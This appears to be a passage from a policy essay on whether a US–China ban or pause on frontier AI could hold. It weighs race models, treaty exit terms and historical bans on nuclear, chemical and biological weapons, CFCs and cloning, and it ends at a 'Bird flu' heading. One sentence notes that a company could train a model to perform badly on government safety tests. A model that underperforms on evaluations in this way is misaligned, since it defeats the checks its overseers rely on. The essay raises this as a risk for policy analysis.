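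Unequal growth from permitted uses of AI could also give a country reason to cheat or withdraw. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years, and China might conclude that compliance was ruining it. Plan A would therefore confine the fastest growth to zones that both countries monitor. Inspectors would need access to much of each country's most valuable industry, and neither government has so far offered such access.

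The planners themselves put the risk that the deal would break down or badly weaken within a decade at 48 percent, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk were the same each year, the deal would have about even odds of surviving from 2029 to the restart in 2040. Individual authors give the whole plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. The scenario explicitly assumes that American leaders make only good choices, while China is meant to follow its own interests.

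### Whether one country could pause alone

Gan's 12-month catch-up time seems to support a pause by the United States alone. In his model, a leader that stops for a year and spends it on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries pause for a year, the chance is only slightly lower, at 27 percent.

But these figures hold only if the leader, once it finishes, makes the follower's AI harmless, for instance by intervening against it. This is close to a pivotal act. If the follower's AI remains dangerous, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. The leader also can't pause for more than 12 months without being overtaken, while two countries pausing together could pause for longer.

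The risk to the United States of pausing alone depends on how much Chinese developers copy American models. *America First* argues that if Chinese developers mostly train on the output of American models, slowing those models would slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case and adds that Chinese companies would have worse models and methods to steal. But *America First* relies mostly on social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate about Kimi K3, and its author calls the argument speculation. Chinese developers have also invented methods that American companies now use.

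A follower that copies can later take the lead. In Lawfare's example, Google published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google's own models. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress would continue if American progress stopped, and even a small change in the assumed lead changes the estimate a lot. Under Gan's simplified formula, with a catch-up time of 12 months, copying accounts for 94 percent of the follower's progress if the follower is four months behind, but 58 percent if it is eight months behind.

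A leader could slow down for longer than it could stop without losing its lead. In Gan's model, it keeps its lead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. But it would have almost no time to respond if the follower sped up.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project proposes that the American government eventually cap each company's risk, perhaps at around 1 percent a month, because slowing is most useful when AI is most capable. In Gan's model, such a cap makes the leader's own AI safer, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader spends longer at the most dangerous level and the follower catches up there. This is a strong reason to prefer an agreement, but it depends on the same assumed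 numbers as the rest of the model.

### What the American and Chinese governments want

Supporters of an agreement think China has good reasons to sign. *Introducing Plan A* argues that Chinese leaders also worry about disruption and loss of control, and that a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. According to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a treaty, also expects China to want one if it binds everyone.

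China may also have less to give up than the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI to improve many industries and services, not to reach artificial general intelligence (Chan, 2026). JPMorganChase similarly describes American strategy as concentrated on the most advanced models and Chinese strategy as increasingly about wide adoption. A pause that let people keep using existing models would interfere less with China's plans than with America's. But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence soon may see little reason to admit foreign auditors to its data centers.

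Opponents fear that restraint would let an authoritarian state take the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. Chinese leaders have warned against "new historical injustices" in AI, which suggests they would reject a treaty that made the American lead permanent.

These two positions make an agreement harder, as Gan's model can illustrate. In his main example, the two countries expect equal control over the future if they race, and cooperation is possible until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating, and cooperation is possible only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, the limit is month 2.9. If the follower expects 55 percent instead, cooperation is possible until month 25.7. An American government that wanted a long pause might therefore have to offer China better terms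 than China's present position would justify, and Congress would probably object.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed a pause, and Trump has openly rejected global regulation of AI. Both governments have accepted talks about AI risks, but talks don't give inspectors any access. So China's willingness to sign a ban is untested, and for now the American government is at least as much of an obstacle as the Chinese one.

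### Ending or leaving an agreement

A treaty needs terms for when it ends and how a member can leave. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None defined when its purpose would be achieved and the whole treaty would lapse. They mostly covered how single members could leave. The required notice ranged from three months under the Biological Weapons Convention to a year under the Paris climate agreement and two years under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

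Finke recommends that an AI treaty require four months' notice to withdraw. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has just bought enough chips to match the leading members. It could build a data center in as little as four months, so members with a longer notice period might still be bound when it began training. The MIRI draft's 12-month notice period would prevent hasty exits but leave members more exposed to this danger. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

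A short notice period also gives the remaining members less warning. During that period, they could prepare to restart AI development on the same day as the departing country, so an open exit is less dangerous than a secret breakout, provided inspectors stay until the period ends. But countries sometimes stop complying without formally withdrawing. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

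A treaty without an exit clause generally binds its members until all of them agree to end it. Finke expects governments to be more likely to cheat on such a treaty, or to refuse to join it, because they can't leave legally.

A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it gives developers a reason to prepare for it. If they expected a pause to end in five years, they could collect data, design larger data centers and stockpile permitted chips, then start huge training runs on the first day after it. The race may then be faster than it would have been without a fixed date. Finke notes that the treaty might need extra rules against such preparation, which would be hard to enforce. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. But a country has less reason to cheat near the end, since it can soon resume legally.

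Finke proposes a five-year treaty during which a new international organization works out when restrictions could safely be relaxed. The members would then have to agree to its conditions. If they didn't, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Governments wouldn't have to define safety in advance, but one that wanted to race could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension.

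Safety-based conditions for relaxing the pause would also have problems. Companies would try to pass the required tests whether or not their AI was safe. If the pause could be relaxed only after a period without serious AI accidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause an accident.

### Companies, armies and researchers

Companies, like governments, would have reasons to break a ban. Those that have raised money on the promise of much better models would lose a lot, and every company would gain by being ready before the others when the pause ended. A pause need not ruin a company, though, because it would save the cost of training new models and could still sell access to old ones. For a temporary American pause, the AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend all their compute on serving customers at first. Later they could do some research again, but would have to use perhaps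 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research.

Some preparations would look like ordinary business. A company could stockpile training data, or have a customer generate data with its model and sell it back. It could describe research on improving its models as safety research. If the rules became stricter as models improved, it could train a model to do badly on the government's tests. The AI Futures Project would ban purchases of AI-generated data, give auditors the same access as employees, and require companies to publish most of the results they get with compute set aside for safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Under a treaty, though, publication could also help a hidden project abroad.

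Armies have less reason to accept restraint, because they can't know what a hostile army is building in secret. They also have the best excuse for keeping inspectors out. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defenses against nuclear missiles for 30 years. President George W. Bush said the treaty kept his government from protecting Americans against attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. If an AI treaty had the same clause, a government that thought it needed a military AI could use it to leave.

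Researchers who do forbidden work get the rewards themselves, while everyone shares the danger. A government could offer them money, prestige and protection from prosecution, and some would believe they were protecting their country. Many others want restraint. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. If people like them refused to join a secret project, it would be smaller, but it would be staffed by people who worry less about the risks.

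## How bans on other technologies have fared

Governments have banned dangerous technologies before, with very uneven results. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries ended almost all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The Soviet Union promised to give up germ weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly built the largest germ weapons program in history.

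### Nuclear weapons

The Baruch Plan of 1946, the first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons, would have had an international authority manage all dangerous nuclear work in every country, from uranium mining onward. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Neither government would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The order of steps would also matter in an AI treaty. China would have to admit inspectors while American developers still had better models and far more chips, and the United States would have to stop training before it knew what the inspectors would find.

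The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a partial ban. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, provided they pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not use it for weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

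President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. RAND researcher Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that dozens of countries could have built or acquired them since, but only ten have, and South Africa later dismantled its own. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Offering civilian nuclear technology also helped some countries get closer to a weapon. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by offering members access to existing models over the internet, without giving them the parameters.

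Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly visited sites that governments had declared, so Iraq ran its nuclear weapons program elsewhere. Many countries have since agreed to let the IAEA visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples, which can contain traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would face the same kind of cheating, but they couldn't detect a training run through environmental samples because it leaves no particles to collect.

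Iran is now the hardest case. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations in June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing its nuclear sites, but did not report it to the UN Security Council until September 2026. The vote to report it was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto council action, the council will probably do little, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In November the agency still had no access to the bombed sites and could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). That same week, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the government to consider leaving the treaty (La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts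 veut examiner une sortie du TNP*, 2026). Iran remains a member but could leave with three months' notice.

The veto would be a bigger problem for an AI ban that relied on the Security Council to punish violations, because the United States and China could each block any punishment of themselves.

The NPT also did little to restrain the countries that were ahead. By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. In May 2026, a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row, mainly because of a dispute between the United States and Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how the five recognized nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. New START has expired without a replacement.

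If governments copied the NPT's bargain for AI, the leading developers could continue and everyone else would have to stop. That might slow the spread of frontier AI, but the leading developers could still build superintelligence. The Baruch Plan, which failed, is a closer precedent for preventing anyone from building it.

### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids making or keeping biological agents except for peaceful purposes such as vaccine research. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council.

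The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and soon created a supposedly civilian organization, Biopreparat, to hide its violations. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the program was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

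Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, said he had believed that the United States had a secret program too, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Inspections might have corrected this belief, and countries are more willing to keep an agreement if they think their rivals are keeping it.

The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers, whom Scher considers one of the best defenses against secret AI projects. For about 16 years, none of those thousands of employees gave foreign governments a full account of the program. The Soviet Union was a police state that made it very hard to leave. A Chinese military project might be able to keep a secret that large for that long, though an American AI company could hardly do so.

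Diplomats spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the resulting plan in 2001, arguing that inspectors would put commercial and defense secrets at risk without catching cheaters. A laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so inspectors may not be able to tell which it is making. Research on AI algorithms is similarly ambiguous, though training a frontier model is not.

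The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. In 2022 its members put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group, whose mandate runs out in December 2026. By August 2026, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and had five working days left to settle the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Even if delegates reach one, the draft's section on verification mostly sets out what members should discuss next.

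### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stronger inspection system. Since 1997, members have had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. The inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants. By 2023, they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile the 193 members had declared, according to UN News' *Syria* (2025). That came to more than 72,000 tonnes.

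Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some back, and its forces went on to use sarin and chlorine. The convention's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, a largely symbolic penalty, and restored them in 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In May 2026, an official of the new government said it had found munitions and raw materials from Assad's secret program. Inspectors had been working in Syria since 2013 but had not found these before the government changed.

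Powerful members have even less to fear from enforcement. Ukraine has reported more than 10,000 Russian violations since 2022, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, which objects that nobody has yet officially assigned blame. Russia denies using chemical weapons. The organization's staff can open an investigation only if a member asks, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

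The Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded in destroying stockpiles in large part because the major powers had little desire to keep them. Troops with masks and protective suits can survive many chemical attacks, and countries with nuclear weapons already have a more frightening deterrent. Governments expect advanced AI to be much more useful to them than chemical weapons were.

The inspections of commercial plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention are more encouraging. Chemical companies also have trade secrets, yet they have accepted inspectors for almost 30 years, partly because the convention doesn't restrict their main business. A halt to frontier AI, however, would take away much of what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to sell.

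### Human cloning

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned human reproductive cloning. In Britain the penalty is up to ten years in prison. The United States has no federal law specifically against it, although several states forbid it and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt. No international body checks laboratories for violations.

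Countries also tried to negotiate a treaty against human cloning. Almost all of them opposed cloning babies, but some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. The talks ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if governments agreed that nobody should build superintelligence but disagreed about which other training runs or research to forbid.

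No one has shown that they have cloned a person. The company Clonaid claimed to have done so in 2002 but never produced any evidence. Laws against human cloning probably discouraged some attempts, but few people had a strong reason to try. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, and at that failure rate cloning a baby would have been dangerous and expensive. Most infertile couples had better options, and neither armies nor large companies had much to gain. Cloning is therefore weak evidence about whether a ban would hold if breaking it could bring wealth or military power.

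### Ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol did more than the other four bans to end an established commercial activity. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Countries signed the protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it. Under it, rich countries stopped making CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Rich countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. Production and use of the substances the protocol controls have fallen by about 99 percent, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

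Governments report how much of the banned chemicals they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the gases in the air. It took scientists about six years to notice one violation. In 2018, they reported that annual emissions of one of the chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. A year later, researchers traced roughly half or more of the increase to eastern China, where some manufacturers were using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper. China closed illegal factories, and emissions soon fell.

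Few companies made CFCs, which helped the ban on them succeed, and few make advanced AI chips. Governments could also copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and its fund for helping developing countries comply. But companies had replacements for CFCs, and the largest producer, DuPont, could make money selling them. A country that gives up the most capable AI has no equally capable substitute, though existing models and specialized systems would meet many needs.

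The Montreal Protocol could also withstand some cheating, because the damage to the ozone layer depended on the total amount of gas released. A few thousand illegal tonnes delay the layer's recovery slightly. By contrast, if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, a ban on AI development that stopped 99 percent of projects could still fail completely.

### What separates the better cases from the worse

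The table compares the five cases and adds frontier AI. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Technology | Expected benefit of cheating | Visibility | Capable actors | Substitutes | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | High for large plants and tests | Dozens of states | Protection by a nuclear ally | Sanctions, sometimes attack |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, but possibly high | Low | Many states and some small groups | Other weapons | Weak |
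| Chemical weapons | Low for major powers, higher for weak regimes | Medium | Most states with a chemical industry | Other weapons | Loss of votes, sanctions, occasional airstrikes |
| Human cloning | Low | Low | Specialized laboratories in many countries | Fertility treatment, adoption | Prison in some countries |
| CFCs | Modest savings | High, with a delay | Chemical makers in many countries | Good | Trade restrictions, loss of aid |
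| Frontier AI | Possibly very high | High for large training runs, low for algorithms | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Partial | None in force |

Cheating seems most likely when the expected benefit is high and both visibility and penalties are low. The Soviet biological weapons program met all three conditions, and secret AI research by a major power would too. Large training runs are more like nuclear weapons programs, because both offer large benefits but need conspicuous facilities. Cloning was easy to hide, but hardly anyone wanted to do it.

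Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most, particularly because the features affect one another. Good substitutes for CFCs, for instance, also reduced the benefit of cheating. The table shows one clear advantage for a ban on frontier AI, which is that few actors can develop it, though better algorithms and spreading knowledge could gradually increase their number.

### Technologies that people gave up

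In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that governments delayed or abandoned for reasons other than treaties. States considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet, partly because of rivalry between officials. In England, people neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

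Maas argues that such lists undercount restraint. A terrible weapon becomes widely known once a state builds it, but a dropped proposal may leave only a few papers in an archive. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Suppose states seriously considered 100 weapons, built 60 and dropped 40. If historians know about all 60 that were built but only ten of the 40 that were dropped, they will think states held back in 14 percent of cases rather than 40 percent.

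The opposite mistake is to count every abandoned project as evidence that bans can work. If 30 of those 40 weapons were useless, states held back on only ten of the 70 that were worth building, which is again 14 percent. Maas's list includes doubtful examples. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but few military targets could justify a bomb that size. Engineers never solved the cost and safety problems of nuclear-powered aircraft. In the early 1990s, the American defense research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to develop thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing, but other people carried on with AI research.

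The abandoned nuclear weapons programs are better evidence, because a nuclear weapon can protect a government from invasion. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, stopped their programs under American pressure. But both depended on the United States for protection, which gave it a lot of influence over them. Nobody has similar influence over the United States or China.

Maas doesn't claim that this history makes a halt to AI likely. States have found it easier to give up a technology when its benefits were a long way off, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. The first two conditions hardly apply to AI, since many companies already sell useful products while developing more advanced systems.

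Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that people gave up despite a large incentive to pursue them. The figures below are from his table in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
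| Nuclear power in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and public opposition |
| Vaccine challenge trials for COVID-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards |

Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. This can give an answer sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease.

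The people who could have pursued these technologies might not have received these large sums themselves. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt the evidence. Cooling the planet might cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but whoever paid would share the benefit with the whole world. Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more if its vaccine had come out a month earlier. An AI company, by contrast, can charge its customers, and Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI by early 2023.

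Nuclear power is a better test, since utilities can sell electricity. American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply, so restricting the technology's use slowed its development. A ban on selling new models might slow AI development in a similar way by reducing companies' income. But a company with enough money could keep improving a model it used only internally, and the model might even help with the work.

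In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however profitable it might be, and that the United States also restricts medicines, housing and much else of value. They think much of this regulation goes too far, so they are less likely to be exaggerating its power out of support for it. Still, drug companies keep developing new medicines under these rules. These examples show that governments can slow profitable industries, but they are weaker evidence that governments can stop one everywhere.

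### Which comparison fits which kind of AI

Vermeer argues that the right comparison depends on what AI turns out to be like. He compares it with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering.

If dangerous AI needs great resources and equipment that governments can monitor, he thinks something like the IAEA could work. If AI poses little danger, governments could leave most decisions to companies and technical groups, as they did with the internet. For the hardest case, AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he sees some use in the example of genetic engineering, where scientists agreed on limits before governments wrote rules. He warns against copying the American controls on encryption, which may have cost American software companies sales abroad.

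Nuclear inspections are a reasonable model for policing large training runs of frontier AI, but algorithms and open-weight models spread more like encryption.

AI models are also harder to eliminate than chemical weapons because they can be copied. OPCW inspectors could weigh chemical weapons and watch workers destroy them, and a country that wanted more had to make them again. A copy of a frontier model can be hidden on a few drives and run whenever its owner gets enough chips. An AI treaty would therefore have to keep controlling chips even after its members had stopped all forbidden training.

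The best reason to think a ban on AI development could work is that only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips. By contrast, uranium comes from many countries, and most industrial countries can make dangerous chemicals. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built its own nuclear industry in a few years. A country that lost access to TSMC's factories and ASML's machines would probably need much longer to replace them. Governments would have to use this advantage while it lasted, since a country that expected a ban would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry first.

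Commercial demand makes AI development harder to stop. The NPT could offer countries nuclear power without nuclear weapons, because inspectors can tell fuel for a power plant from uranium ready for a bomb. But improvements that make an AI model more useful to customers may also make it more dangerous. A treaty could let people keep using existing models, but companies and governments would give up a larger benefit each year if AI would otherwise have kept improving.

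Governments also have to agree that the danger is real. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol little more than two years later. The NPT came after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and years of nuclear tests. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that the catastrophic risks of AI were still too speculative for that kind of agreement, but a serious incident might change this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 has not persuaded the American or Chinese government to support a halt.

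## How scientists have restrained their own research

Scientists have sometimes held back dangerous work before any government required it. Biologists suspended some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 until they could agree on safety rules. In 1939, physicists tried to keep discoveries about nuclear fission secret, but one laboratory refused and the attempt failed in about three weeks.

### How a norm stops research

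A norm works mostly because researchers depend on other people. Someone who wants to do a forbidden experiment usually needs a grant, a laboratory, colleagues and somewhere to publish, and the people who would provide these can refuse. If the work involves human subjects, an ethics board also has to approve it. Many researchers never propose such an experiment, because they agree with the norm or don't want a reputation for breaking it.

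Funders have the most power, since they can refuse to fund work before it starts. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave patients in Italy and Israel an experimental gene treatment that his university had not approved. He lost federal grants and gave up the leadership of his division. But a public funder's disapproval matters much less when a company or a rich donor can replace the grant.

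Journals can deny researchers credit for forbidden work, but only after the researchers have done it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that others could easily misuse, because two published studies had just raised fears that they could help people make biological weapons. Authors whose papers are rejected can still post them online, and a company that keeps its methods secret doesn't need a journal.

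Employers can dismiss a researcher, but they won't if they want the results. Ethics boards see only what researchers submit. Under American federal rules, they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so a board could approve an experiment that was safe for its subjects but dangerous for everyone else. Colleagues may notice problems that the formal checks miss, but they often keep quiet.

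Conscience can restrain scientists even when nobody monitors them, but they may change their minds. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a fission bomb might be possible and, according to Bostrom and colleagues, vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on one and told colleagues in Britain about the idea. He later left the American bomb project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

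### Fission secrecy, 1939–40

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs the physicists' attempt from letters and interviews. Leo Szilard had wanted something like it since 1935, when he suggested that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would never work, disliked the idea of secret science, and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents.

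In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Paris too but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their discovery that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split.

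The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to delay their papers if the majority wanted to, and Szilard and his friends began recruiting other laboratories. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, which published nearly all important American physics, also joined. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the secret would last. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, which would delay printing but record the date to protect each author's claim to have been first.

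Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He also doubted that everyone would obey a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, his team might have trouble raising money for nuclear power. A news report had also given the false impression that an American laboratory had already announced the French discovery.

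Columbia then published too. On April 22, the French reported that each fission released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany told their governments that a bomb might be possible. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, likewise attributes the collapse largely to Joliot-Curie's refusal. Secrecy might still have failed if he had agreed, because German scientists already knew that fission was important, and copies of the private papers might have reached them.

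A second attempt to keep results secret did better because Europe was at war. In 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish this and Fermi lost his temper, but the senior physicist at Columbia took Szilard's side. German scientists measured carbon's absorption later that year, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war.

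The secrecy was still incomplete in June 1940, when two physicists at Berkeley published a step toward plutonium without seeing its relevance to bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send every paper on fission to a committee he ran. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published on fission. The government had declined to take on this role itself. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, and Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make a name for themselves.

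The lack of publications was itself a clue to the secret work. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that foreign journals had stopped printing articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one too. Flerov may have noticed sooner because no American had responded to the discovery he helped make in 1940, that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. Soviet intelligence also confirmed that a Western project existed, so Flerov's letter was only one reason for the Soviet project.

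Breit's committee kept results from Germany, but it never tried to stop the research. American physicists went on working toward a bomb and finished it in 1945.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

Genetic engineers stopped some of their experiments in the 1970s. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Other scientists worried about what would happen if bacteria carrying such DNA escaped. In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, and the moratorium held for seven months. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call it the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

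About 140 scientists, along with a few lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. After four days they agreed to match safety measures to the danger of each experiment and to use bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They ruled out some experiments for the time being, including some with genes for toxins. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into conditions for its grants.

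Fear of Congress helped the scientists at Asilomar agree on guidelines. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* reports that legislators were ready to impose strict rules if the meeting failed, and that one participant called the guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Biologists who wanted to resume their research therefore had a good reason to support the guidelines.

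The NIH's rules were harder to keep once money and fame were at stake. In 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet approved. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Companies that took no NIH money didn't have to follow the rules, though many chose to.

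Critics say Asilomar reduced a large question to one of laboratory safety. The scientists discussed how to contain bacteria, but not who should own the new organisms or whether people should engineer living things at all. The people deciding also stood to gain from the research. Blue and Hogan cite the scholar Ben Hurlbut, who objects that experts shaped the rules before the public could say what it wanted from the technology. When some of the original organizers met again in 2000 with ethicists, lawyers and officials, they agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because so many scientists had commercial interests by then.

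Berg thought the meeting succeeded because its agenda was limited to risks that technical experts could do something about. He is probably right that 140 people could not have settled the ethics of genetic engineering in four days. But they agreed on how to continue the research, as the organizers had intended from the start, so the meeting is a much better precedent for a short pause than for giving up a line of research. Many of the dangers they feared also turned out to be exaggerated, so the rules could be loosened over time without a disaster.

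### Bird flu

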